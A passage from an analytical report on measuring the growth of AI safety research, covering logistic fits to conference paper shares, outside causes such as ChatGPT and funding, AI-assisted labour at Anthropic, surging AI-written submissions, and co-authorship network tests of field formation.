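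The second test uses shares, which are less sensitive to the growth of the conferences. The odds of a share are the share divided by the remainder. In 2025 there were 744 safety papers and 11,505 others, so the odds were 0.065. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If a share follows a logistic curve from 0% to 100%, its log-odds increase by the same amount every year.

At the three conferences, the log-odds rose by 0.37 in 2022, 0.47 in 2023, 1.03 in 2024, 0.40 in 2025 and 0.34 in 2026. The 2024 rise looks like a single jump in a series that otherwise rises by about 0.4 a year, which increases the odds by about half each year. The last three numbers would look like a slowdown without the earlier years for comparison.

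The small drop from 0.40 to 0.34 is not evidence of a slowdown either. With this many papers, chance alone produces margins of error of about 0.13 and 0.10, respectively. The 2026 figure also leaves out NeurIPS, which has the latest submission deadline of the three conferences. This makes the 2026 papers a few months older on average, which lowers the measured share if the share is rising over time.

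Silva's counts give nearly the same result. The log-odds rose by an average of 0.37 a year from 2020 to 2023, by 1.01 in 2024 and by 0.49 in 2025. Silva places "the inflection" between 2023 and 2024, but uses the word to mean when growth sped up. Neither set of conference data shows an inflection point in the stricter sense.

There is a weakness in the second test as well. It assumes a ceiling of 100%, and nobody expects every machine-learning paper to be about safety. For a lower ceiling c, the analyst replaces the odds with s/(c − s), where s is the share. The table compares two ceilings:

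| Rise in log-odds | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100% | 0.47 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Ceiling of 20% | 0.49 | 1.16 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Apart from the jump in 2024, both rows are close to constant, so the data fit both ceilings about equally well. But with a ceiling of 20%, the share would reach its midpoint of 10% in 2027 and its growth would then slow, while with a ceiling of 100%, it would not reach its midpoint of 50% until the early 2030s.

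### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The historian Derek de Solla Price argued in the early 1960s that science as a whole could not keep growing exponentially and that its growth would have to become logistic. Growth does have to slow eventually, but we can't predict when from that fact alone, and fitting the curve more carefully does not solve the problem.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that an S-shaped curve combines a growth process with a damping process that takes over later. Early data contain plenty of information about the growth but almost none about the damping. In one of their examples, a field grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, when damping starts. Two such fields that differ only in their ceilings have identical histories until they reach half the lower ceiling, so even perfect data from that period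 could not distinguish them.

The ceiling of a true logistic curve is a little easier to estimate, because there is slight damping from the beginning. Three exact measurements are enough to determine the curve, but real measurements contain noise. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy measurements from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. The estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate, but single estimates varied more than these averages suggest. This was also a favourable case, since the method assumed that the curve was logistic and that the ceiling was no higher than 2. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) likewise found an extremely wide range of possible ceilings when the data covered only the early and middle parts of a logistic curve.

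The errors also tend to go in one direction. According to Sandberg and colleagues, early fits usually put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. Their example is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later analysts kept predicting an imminent peak while production went on rising. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect sudden damping. The estimate of 973 safety papers shows the same bias, with an inflection point between 2024 and 2025, just before the latest data in the fit.

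People who favour logistic forecasts accept much of this. Theodore Modis wrote in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that he had fitted two or three such curves a day for 22 years. He and Alain Debecker studied the errors in these fits by fitting some 35,000 curves to simulated data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. Their rule of thumb applies when the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%. *Forecasting* (2020) warns that programs for fitting logistic curves often set the ceiling too low, and mentions the view that no estimate made before the midpoint is trustworthy.

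Nobody can check whether this rule applies to AI safety, because you would need to know the ceiling already to tell whether the data cover half of the range. The second condition is also doubtful, because estimates of how many technical FTEs there were in 2016 more than doubled in three years.

Even a visible slowdown may not lead to a peak. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied an epidemic model in which people enter and leave confinement. When a lockdown begins, the curve of infections bends downwards whether or not the measures are strong enough to stop the spread. If they are too weak, infections keep growing exponentially, but more slowly. Using Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, the researchers calculated a 26% chance that the existing measures would bring the epidemic to a peak. It did peak around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March,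 a day after their data ended. The forecasts remained uncertain even when they used simulated data without errors.

The same statistical point applies to a research field, although its growth depends more on funding and interest than on contagion. If the number of safety papers grows more slowly after 2024 than during it, the field may be approaching a ceiling, or it may have settled into slower exponential growth after an unusual year. A future change in funding could alter the field's curve as much as the stricter lockdown altered the epidemic's.

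Outside knowledge can help if it limits the possible ceilings, as population size firmly does for an epidemic. AI safety has no comparable limit, and analogies with neighbouring fields are unreliable. Safety had overtaken AI ethics by 2025, although in 2023, when safety made up 1.5% of papers at Silva's ten conferences, an analyst could reasonably have taken the 5–7% share of AI ethics as a likely ceiling.

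A turning point is easier to recognise after it has passed. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika virus in Brazil, found that estimates of the epidemic's final size became stable once the data extended slightly past the turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that the turning points of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto could have been detected 5 to 10 days after they occurred. Health authorities had new figures every day, but most counts of AI safety papers and researchers are yearly, so collecting a similar number of observations after a turning point would take 5 to 10 years.

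## Separating the field's own growth from outside causes

The number of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025, a 7.4-fold increase. Researchers may have joined the field because the work had started to produce results. But ChatGPT, new grants or tools that make papers easier to write could have caused the same rise, whatever phase of the S-curve the field was in.

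### Splitting the growth into two factors

The number of safety papers equals the number of accepted papers times safety's share of them. From 2023 to 2025, accepted papers grew 1.85-fold and safety's share grew 4-fold, so the number of safety papers grew 7.4-fold. On a log scale, the growth of the conferences accounts for 31% of that increase (ln 1.85 divided by ln 7.4) and the rise in share for 69%. For 2019 to 2025, the split is 34% and 66%.

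The first factor captures anything that increases the number of papers on every topic by the same proportion. The second combines the field's own growth with the effects of any outside cause that favours safety over other topics.

| Outside cause | How it adds safety papers | Does using the share remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of machine learning | More students, researchers and conference places in every topic | Yes |
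| ChatGPT and open-weight models | More interest in how language models behave, and models that anyone can experiment on | Only the part common to all topics |
| Philanthropic, government and company money | Pays for salaries, training programmes and computing | Not if the money is for safety |
| Regulation | Creates demand for tests and safeguards | No |
| Relabelling | Authors describe work they would have done anyway as safety | No |
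| AI research and writing tools | Lower the cost of each paper | Only if they lower it equally in every topic |

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, matter especially for interpretability because researchers can't examine the inside of a model that is only available through a company's website. Regulation works more slowly. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, which gives companies a reason to pay for research on testing.

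Relabelling is easy because, as ETO points out, the leading research repositories have no single category for AI safety. An analyst can test for it by deleting words such as "safe" and "aligned" from the abstracts and classifying the papers again. If relabelling explains much of the growth, recent papers should lose their safety classification more often than old ones. The mix of topics at the three conferences is some evidence against relabelling. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023, and work on deception and dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing. Renaming old robustness research would not have produced those topics.

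### Who wrote the additional papers

The compilers of the conference data searched each safety paper's first page and acknowledgements for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The proportion of papers with such a link fell from 56% in 2019 (5 of 9) to 16% in 2026 (150 of 954). Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline, but about a third of the papers from 2020 to 2025 have a link, which also fits a decline. The compilers think they missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17.5%. Their use of a fixed list is a more serious problem, because the list may omit university groups that took up safety recently, and papers from those groups would then count as coming from outside the field.

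The number of papers with a link grew 30-fold, and the number without one grew 201-fold, from 4 to 804. The conferences grew 4.4-fold over the same period, so even excluding papers without a link, safety's share of accepted papers rose nearly sevenfold.

The growth outside the known organisations may mean that safety has spread into mainstream research because people there found questions they could make progress on, which would fit the accelerating phase. Alternatively, many of the new papers may use the vocabulary of safety but do little for its problems. In that case, the count overstates the effort, and the field is earlier on its curve than its size suggests. The compilers acknowledge that the count can include papers only vaguely relevant to realistic risks.

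Their data could help decide between the two, because a language model scored every safety paper on a seven-point scale for how centrally it addresses safety. If dilution is the explanation, papers without a link should score lower, and the average should fall as they become more common. If safety has spread, the two groups should score about the same. But the compilers found that language models judge relevance to existential risk poorly, so people should ideally read a sample with the authors' names and employers removed.

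Under the broad definition, dedicated safety organisations were never the main producers of safety research. The ten organisations with the most safety articles in ETO's Research Almanac for 2019 to 2024 are seven universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two technology companies. A falling share for dedicated organisations is therefore evidence only about the narrow field.

### Comparing safety with similar topics

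One way to remove the effect of outside causes is to divide the growth of AI safety research by the growth of a comparison topic that the same causes affected. The result is excess growth, the part that the shared causes do not explain.

ETO's *The state of global AI research* allows a comparison of growth from 2017 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. Safety articles grew by 315%, all AI articles and computer vision each by 121%, language processing by 104% and robotics by 54%. The number of safety articles therefore rose 1.9-fold relative to all AI articles and 2.7-fold relative to robotics articles. Safety was already growing faster than all of these topics before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't be the only cause of its growth.

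How fast AI safety research grew relative to other AI research from 2019 to 2024 depends on the comparison. Chinese safety articles grew 4.65-fold, which is 2.1 times the growth of all Chinese AI articles. But ETO reports that Chinese articles on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and multi-agent systems, grew 3.68-fold, so safety articles grew only 1.3 times as much as those. In the United States, safety articles grew 1.2 times as much as all AI articles and 1.3 times as much as autonomy articles. Articles about large language models grew by 886% worldwide, faster than safety articles did in nine of the ten countries that publish the most on safety.

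The method assumes that the two topics would have grown in parallel without the effect being isolated. AI as a whole is a doubtful comparison because ChatGPT boosted language research more than most other areas. Using all language-model papers would overcorrect, since many safety papers are about language models and would count in both the numerator and the denominator. A better comparison would be language-model papers from the same conferences on topics unrelated to safety, such as translation or making models cheaper to run. An analyst should pick two or three such topics in advance and report the range of results.

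Citations need the same treatment. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that citation impact increased and knowledge spread faster in all five subfields they compared. If safety papers collect citations faster than they used to, the analyst has to subtract this common trend before attributing any remaining increase to safety research itself.

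### Before and after a dated event

An interrupted time series tests whether a trend changed when something happened. The analyst fits

y = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

where y is the log-odds of safety's share, t is the year and T is the first year in which the event could have had its full effect. D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The earlier trend is b, the sudden jump is c, and d is the change in trend afterwards.

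OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the deadline for ICLR 2023 and about two months before the one for ICML 2023, so 2024 was the first year in which authors at all three conferences had time to respond. With T = 2024, the conference data give b = 0.34, c = 0.75 and d = 0.03. The 2024 jump therefore roughly doubled the odds, and the trend afterwards was almost the same as before. The trend from 2019 to 2023 predicts 180 safety papers in 2024, but the conferences accepted 370. Starting the trend in 2020 or 2021 changes the prediction to 158 or 202.

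A single jump with little change in trend suggests a one-off outside cause more than a field entering its accelerating phase, when growth should stay faster. But the fit estimates four parameters from only eight yearly points, so it could easily miss a moderate change in trend.

The method also can't show which event caused the jump. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had become large funders of AI safety, collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT came out. Meta released the open-weight model Llama 2 in July 2023, and the British government set up an AI Safety Institute that November. Monthly counts of preprints would help separate the effects of these events. ETO's broad yearly counts, which include preprints, already fit the general picture, since their especially big jump came in 2023, a year before the one in the conference counts. Adding a comparison topic to the model would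 control for events that affected both topics.

### Funding with a delay

A grant for a doctoral student may take two or three years to produce a conference paper, while a summer training programme may take less than one. An analyst can estimate how much of the growth comes from funding by relating each year's growth in papers to growth in funding that year and in each of the previous two or three years. Any growth that remains when funding is constant may come from the field itself.

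A model can separate the effect of funding from the field's own growth only if funders don't respond to the growth they expect. If they give more to AI safety because they see it starting to grow quickly, funding and papers will rise together even if the money makes no difference. A useful check is to add next year's funding to the model. Future grants can't cause present papers, so if next year's funding predicts this year's papers, funders are probably following the field, or both are responding to something else.

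In their acknowledgements, 120 of the 2,328 conference papers credit the foundation Open Philanthropy, 10 credit the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 credit the Future of Life Institute. At most about 6% of the papers therefore credit these philanthropic funders, so it is hard to explain a fourfold rise in share by grants for particular papers. Philanthropy could still have had a much larger indirect effect, for example by paying to train people whom universities and companies later hired.

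Eight yearly totals are too few to estimate several delays at once. Comparing organisations would give more data. If money is the cause, groups that received grants in 2022 should have grown earlier than similar groups that received them in 2024.

### AI as part of the workforce

All of these methods treat a researcher as a fixed unit of effort, and this has become less true during 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September and summarised in a Reuters article on KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports figures on the company's own work. In August Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. It collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

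IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic rated AI involvement in its own work. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude examined how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated that kind of task on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

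The 26% figure is a share of the work, so it doesn't measure how much more work gets done. A company could reach the same share by doing more research with the same staff or the same research with fewer people. The figure also covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, most of which isn't safety research, and it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own model.

In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, but 12% of the part used for research that AI itself carried out. Both figures are low estimates, because work that advanced safety and capability equally was counted as capability. About 30,000 AI agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. If 12% of them worked on safety, that would be about 3,600 agents, more than three times the roughly 1,000 people who work on alignment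 and control worldwide. An agent is not equivalent to a full-time worker, and many agents do small or repetitive jobs, but a headcount of people leaves them out entirely.

Turning this into units of human effort is difficult. According to a summary by Globaia, the independent evaluator METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible, and attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Many safety problems are not well specified, so AI may speed up work on them less.

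Progress appears to grow more slowly than labour. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that overall progress would double if everyone worked about 5 times as fast, while Anthropic's own estimate implies a figure closer to 40. If progress is proportional to labour raised to some power, that power is 0.43 on the first estimate and 0.19 on the second, so doubling everyone's working speed would increase progress by 35% or 14%. These estimates concern AI development, which depends heavily on computing power. Safety research usually needs less of it, as IT之家 notes, so labour probably matters more there.

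Increases in code are an even less direct guide. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR considered researchers who spend half their time on things other than coding. If that half can't be sped up and they write no unnecessary code, even instant coding can at most double their output. Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are also unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

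Any conversion rate will also go out of date quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### Papers that take less effort to write

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. This exceeds the 1,200 to 1,600 that the organisers had thought reasonable to expect, even though they limited each author to five papers and required a video with every submission. The number of theorists can hardly have doubled in a year. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the increase to AI tools that let people make progress on important open problems without understanding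 them. Some of the additional papers may therefore contain real results, but the amount of human work behind a paper has changed.

The machine-learning conferences that supply the safety counts are changing faster. ICLR had 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. The three conferences have usually accepted 20% to 30% of submissions. At those rates, ICLR 2027 would accept 12,000 to 18,000 papers, at least about as many as all three conferences accepted in 2025. If the organisers limit places instead, the count will depend on the size of the conference. Either way, the yearly series will be hard to continue past 2026. The growth from 2023 to 2025 came before the steepest part of the rise in submissions, so AI tools probably explain less of it.

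Reviewing rules are starting to affect counts too. Under its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language-processing conferences, will review only as many as its reviewers can handle and will allocate some of the places by lottery. Authors with no available publication record sent in 38% of about 17,000 submissions in May 2026. Some were presumably genuine newcomers and others were sending spam, but a count of new authors would include both.

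A submission doesn't even prove that anyone did the research. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with results labeled as hypothetical in the papers themselves, or with blanks in place of results. Shah notes that this doesn't show whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to mislead. Twenty papers out of 60,000 is a negligible share, but Shah counted only clear cases, so the true number may be higher. In a related test described by the journal TMLR, an editor questioned authors about ten submissions that were due to be rejected without review. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own papers. An editor had already judged these ten to be weak, so the result can't be extended to submissions in general.

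### Corrected measures

To measure effort, an analyst should record human FTEs, computing power used for safety research and the share of tasks that AI leads as three separate series. The analyst can then multiply human FTEs by m, the amount of labour a person supplies with AI's help relative to a person without it. With 600 technical FTEs, 2,000 to 3,100 researcher-years so far and no new hires, cumulative effort doubles in 3.3 to 5.2 years if m = 1 and in 1.7 to 2.6 years if m = 2, though the headcount is the same in both cases. Nobody has measured m for AI safety, so it makes sense to report results for several values, such as 1, 2 and 5.

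An analyst can treat AI labour as effort, which moves the field to the right along the curve, or as a tool that makes each researcher more effective, which raises the slope. Both are defensible, but doing both at once counts the same gain twice. Treating it as effort is more natural when AI does work that a person would otherwise have done.

Computing power can serve as a check because outsiders may be able to verify it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But one company's figures for one week don't establish a trend, and other companies would need to publish theirs using the same definition.

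For output, the simplest correction is to have experts read a random sample of each year's safety papers, without knowing which year each paper comes from, and count those with a result they would use in their own work. Suppose 40% of 1,000 papers are useful in one year and 15% of 3,000 are useful in the next. The number of papers has tripled, but the number of useful ones has risen only 12.5%, from 400 to 450.

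Disclosure rules could let researchers count papers separately by how much AI contributed, and so show whether growth comes mainly from papers that AI largely wrote. STOC now requires authors to be human and to disclose any substantive use of AI. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls for journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to make detailed disclosure compulsory. But disclosures depend on honesty, and people who submit many papers they don't understand have the least reason to be honest. There is also no comparable record for earlier years, so for now disclosures can help correct future counts but not the growth up to 2025.

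## Testing whether researchers have formed a connected field

Counts of papers and researchers, even corrected ones, can be the same for one community of 1,000 people and for 200 groups of five that never work together. The difference matters because methods and trained people move more easily between groups that collaborate. If set-up costs are holding a field back, its co-authorship network should begin as scattered fragments and join up as researchers settle on common questions and techniques. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) tests for this by checking whether the network grows denser and whether most authors come to belong to a single connected group.

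### The densification exponent

The analyst links any two authors who have written a paper together in the field, and keeps every link once it exists. With N authors and E links so far, the relation

E = E0 × N^α

fits most fields well. E0 is a constant for each field and α is the densification exponent. If α is 1, links grow in proportion to authors, so the average author always has the same number of co-authors. If α is above 1, that average rises as the field grows, because it equals 2E/N, or 2 × E0 × N^(α−1).

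Suppose a field grows from 1,000 to 3,000 authors while its links increase from 2,500 to 9,300. Then

α = ln(9,300/2,500) / ln(3,000/1,000) = 1.314/1.099 ≈ 1.2

The average number of co-authors per author has risen from 5 to 6.2, and each further doubling of the field would raise it by about 15%. If there had been only 7,500 links at the later date, α would have been exactly 1.

An estimate of α from two dates is fragile. If the data miss a tenth of the links at the later date, α drops from 1.2 to 1.1. A better estimate is the slope of a line fitted to ln E against ln N for every year.

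### The connected-group threshold

In a connected group, a chain of joint papers leads from every author to every other. *Scale-Free Identity* (Lietz, 2016) recounts Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's result that if links form at random, a giant connected group appears once people have more than one link on average. The average usually has to be higher in co-authorship networks, because many links only join people who wrote the same paper. Five people who write a single isolated paper together have four links each and no connection to anyone else. In the nine fields that Bettencourt and Kaiser studied, the giant group appeared when authors had between 1.65 and 4.01 links on average.

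To find the threshold, the analyst tracks two quantities as the field grows. P is the share of authors in the largest group. S measures the size of the other groups:

S = Σ s² × n(s) / N

where n(s) is the number of groups with s authors, leaving out the largest group. For 1,000 authors, S is about 5 if they form 200 groups of five and 47.5 if they form 20 groups of 50. It falls to 0.5 once 900 of them have merged and the rest form 20 groups of five. S therefore peaks around the time when medium-sized groups start to merge, and P climbs afterwards. The number of authors at this point is the critical size.

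| Field | Authors in the data | α | Critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 66,629 | 1.05 | 18 |
| Scrapie and prions | 14,620 | 1.12 | 61 |
| Cosmological inflation | 3,410 | 1.38 | 114 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 4,190 | 1.17 | 157 |
| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 1.22 | 171 |
| Cosmic strings | 2,292 | 1.21 | 228 |
| String theory | 25,022 | 1.36 | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 333,990 | 1.36 | 1,460 |
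| Sustainability science | 36,984 | 1.27 | 6,285 |

The critical sizes differ so much between fields that nobody can infer AI safety's threshold from its headcount, but they show that the threshold comes early. Sustainability science reached it with 17% of the authors it would eventually have in the data, cosmic strings with 10%, and the other seven fields with less than 4%. Passing the threshold therefore shows only that a field is beyond the earliest part of its history.

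The figure of 18 for H5N1 deserves little weight. An earlier report, *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), counted 1,281 authors in that field up to 2005, and six more years can hardly explain a fiftyfold increase. Both versions still give an α of 1.05.

### Cold fusion and other contrasts

The 2008 report also covered cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature. The field had 1,637 authors and 871 publications, but no giant group formed, and its α of 0.99 ± 0.02 was the only one in the two studies consistent with 1. Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute this to the lack of any solid experimental or conceptual proof of principle, which left many small efforts with little in common.

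Quantum computing is a more informative case because it allows a before-and-after comparison within one field. The field grew slightly before 1994–95 without becoming denser, then became denser after new quantum algorithms gave researchers a shared framework. H5N1 research grew mainly out of public concern about a pandemic, and its exponent α is barely above 1. Concern about a threat has also driven much of AI safety's growth, so a low α there could reflect what drew people to the field as well as a lack of shared methods.

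The published paper, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur's *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (2009), concludes that "pathological fields" seem never to go through the transition, but its only example is cold fusion. The 2008 report makes the more cautious claim that the transition is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient, since all US patents taken together can become connected in much the same way without being a single field.

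Even "probably necessary" may be too strong. In *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, Citron and Way (2018) sorted 189,000 physics preprints into topics with a language-processing method that used no information about authors. Of 50 topics, 22 went through the whole transition, 17 formed only a loose group whose members stayed far apart, and 9 showed little or no sign of a giant group. Randomly chosen preprints did not reproduce the pattern, so collecting many papers does not by itself explain it. But ten experimental topics formed a large connected group only in a second database with better coverage of experiments, so incomplete data can make a connected field look fragmented. Laboratories in some established fields may also collaborate less often.

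### How a field recruits its authors

Networks can join up only as fast as new people arrive and start publishing. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, modelled this as an epidemic in which people catch an idea from those who already use it. Unlike most infections, a research method takes deliberate study, so the model includes a stage between exposure and use. A simple version is

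dT/dt = β × u × A − κ × T

dA/dt = κ × T − γ × A

Here T is the number of people in training, A is the number of active authors, and u is the share of potential recruits whom nobody has reached yet. Each author interests β people a year while u is close to 1. Training takes 1/κ years on average, and a fraction γ of authors leaves each year.

If every author interests one person a year and nobody leaves, a field with no training delay grows by 172% a year. With one year of training, growth settles at 86% a year, and with two years, at 65%. Shorter training can therefore make the number of authors grow faster even if their research is no more productive.

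As u shrinks, recruitment slows. According to the review *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012), the number of active authors follows a logistic curve for many parameter values. This S shape comes from running out of people to recruit, which can happen even when there is still much to discover.

Bettencourt and colleagues tested such models on the spread of Feynman diagrams, a tool for calculations in particle physics, after the Second World War. They identified users by searching physics journals page by page, because some physicists cited the founding papers without using the diagrams and others used the diagrams without citing anything. How quickly physicists adopted the diagrams depended heavily on local conditions. Adoption was fast in Japan, where new institutions helped physicists share information, and slow in the Soviet Union, where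 isolation and institutional resistance held it back.

The training delay is hard to estimate from a growth curve. *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?* (Kiss, Broom and colleagues, 2009) fitted a similar model to the spread of research on the protein kinesin across disciplines. The best-fitting delay was 4 years by one measure of fit and 15.5 years by another, because a long delay with rapid transmission produces nearly the same curve as a short delay with slow transmission. These delays are for whole disciplines, but the same ambiguity affects estimates for individuals, so measuring training times directly from people's careers is safer.

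A new topic can be detected before it has a name or a recognisable group of authors. In *Early Detection of Research Trends*, Salatino (2018) linked existing topics that appeared in the same papers and measured how quickly those links strengthened. Before a new topic emerged, collaboration between its parent areas sped up significantly. A detection method based on this pattern outperformed four alternatives on 1,408 topics that first appeared between 2000 and 2011. AI safety already has a name, so the method is more useful for spotting subagendas that are about to form.

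### Whether fast growth will last

Rapid recruitment can also end abruptly. *Failed information epidemics* (Ackermann, 2006) describes how an exciting result can draw in many scientists, who publish intensely until others fail to confirm it. Research on cold fusion and on polywater, a supposed new form of water, followed this course. While the excitement lasts, paper counts may look the same as those of a field entering its accelerating phase.

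In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025) looked for a warning sign of collapse in 28,504 biomedical subfields with nearly 1.9 million papers. They used co-authorship to place papers in a "social space", where work by close collaborators lies close together. They defined a subfield's diffusion as the average distance between its papers and the papers citing them. A subfield has low diffusion if most of its citations come from the same circle of people. They also calculated diffusion across topics, but social diffusion predicted collapse better.

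Kang and colleagues counted a subfield as collapsed if its citations, adjusted to make subfields comparable, fell over two years by an amount in the most extreme 0.5% of all such changes. By this measure, 4,480 subfields collapsed. By age 20, 22.5% of subfields in the lowest tenth for social diffusion had collapsed, compared with 9.1% in the highest tenth. After adjusting for size, growth rate, age and other factors, they found that the odds of collapse were 74% higher for subfields one standard deviation below average diffusion than for those one above, with a margin of error from 44% to 111%. Collapse was also more likely where elite scientists wrote a larger share of the papers.

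Two papers illustrate the difference. A 2002 paper reported evidence that the heart contains stem cells that might repair it. It received 55% of its citations within five years, and the social distance of the groups citing it stayed about the same. Outsiders later challenged the work, and by 2018 more than 30 papers from that line of research faced retraction. The other paper, on cancer immunotherapy, received only 12% of its citations in the first five years, but increasingly distant groups took it up, and the research led to a Nobel Prize.

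The index is more useful for ranking many subfields than for predicting whether one will collapse, since even among the least diffused subfields, 77.5% had not collapsed by age 20. Collapse here means a loss of attention, which may happen because a problem is solved. Nobody has calculated the index for AI safety. The share of conference papers linked to known safety organisations is falling, which suggests that the work is spreading socially, but the index depends on who cites the papers rather than who writes them.

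### Safety and ethics researchers

The largest relevant network study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2025), measures how connected AI safety is to AI ethics, whose researchers often disagree with safety researchers about goals. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The author network includes only the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of these papers.

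In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. These percentages are consistent with about 47% of all collaborations being within safety, 36% within ethics and 17% between the two. If the same people had chosen partners at random, about 51% of collaborations would have stayed within one field. The preference for one's own field is therefore strong, but the exact figure depends on how the calculation treats authors whose papers matched keywords from both fields, who make up slightly over half of the 4,564 authors.

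The evidence that a few people connect the two fields is weaker. Roytburg and Miller's abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. When they rewired the links but kept each author's number of co-authors the same, it was 77.0%. Most of the concentration would therefore be expected in any network where a few people have many co-authors.

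They also describe the bridges as fragile, because the share of paths through the top 1% of authors falls to zero after they remove the 100 best-connected people. The top 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so the removal eliminated all of them. The share also falls to zero in the shuffled and rewired networks.

The divide looks milder when measured by distance. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance but more than the 15.0% of pairs within ethics. Within seven steps, the difference between cross-field and same-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

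Roytburg and Miller did not estimate α over time or the size of the largest connected group within safety, so their study doesn't show whether safety alone has passed the threshold. One of their figures shows that 40% of safety–safety pairs can reach each other within seven steps, so at least 40% of these safety authors must belong to one connected group. If all the other groups are small, the share must be at least about 63%. However, some of the connecting chains may run through ethics researchers, and the figure leaves out everyone with a single paper. It is still reasonable evidence that repeat authors at major conferences are past the stage of isolated fragments.

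### Connection without shared questions

The main objection to the test is that a network can grow denser, or join up, for reasons unrelated to shared ideas. Larger teams alone can raise α. Suppose 1,000 authors write 250 papers in teams of four, which creates 1,500 links. Another 2,000 authors then write 400 papers in teams of five, which adds 4,000 links. The number of authors has tripled and the number of links has risen to 5,500, so α is 1.18, almost the same as in the earlier example. Yet no author has written more than one paper, and the largest connected group has five members.

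In this case, the problem would show up in P, since the largest group remains tiny. Shared laboratories are harder to detect because they do connect people. If a company's interpretability and robustness researchers all sign the report on a new model, they join two groups that may have no research question in common. One report with 100 authors creates up to 4,950 links.

*Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, concludes that the field has crossed the connectivity threshold of a mature scientific community, but attributes this partly to machine-learning collaborations between institutions, which connected previously isolated clusters to the giant group. It also notes that two families of publications among the 34 journals and conferences it covers now share some authors.

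Bettencourt and Kaiser themselves suggest a general cause from outside the field. Young scientists now usually spend several years in postdoctoral posts, and their moves connect institutions in almost every discipline. These posts last about a third longer in biomedicine than in physics, which may be why the biomedical fields have lower exponents. In AI safety, researchers who move between companies would have a similar effect.

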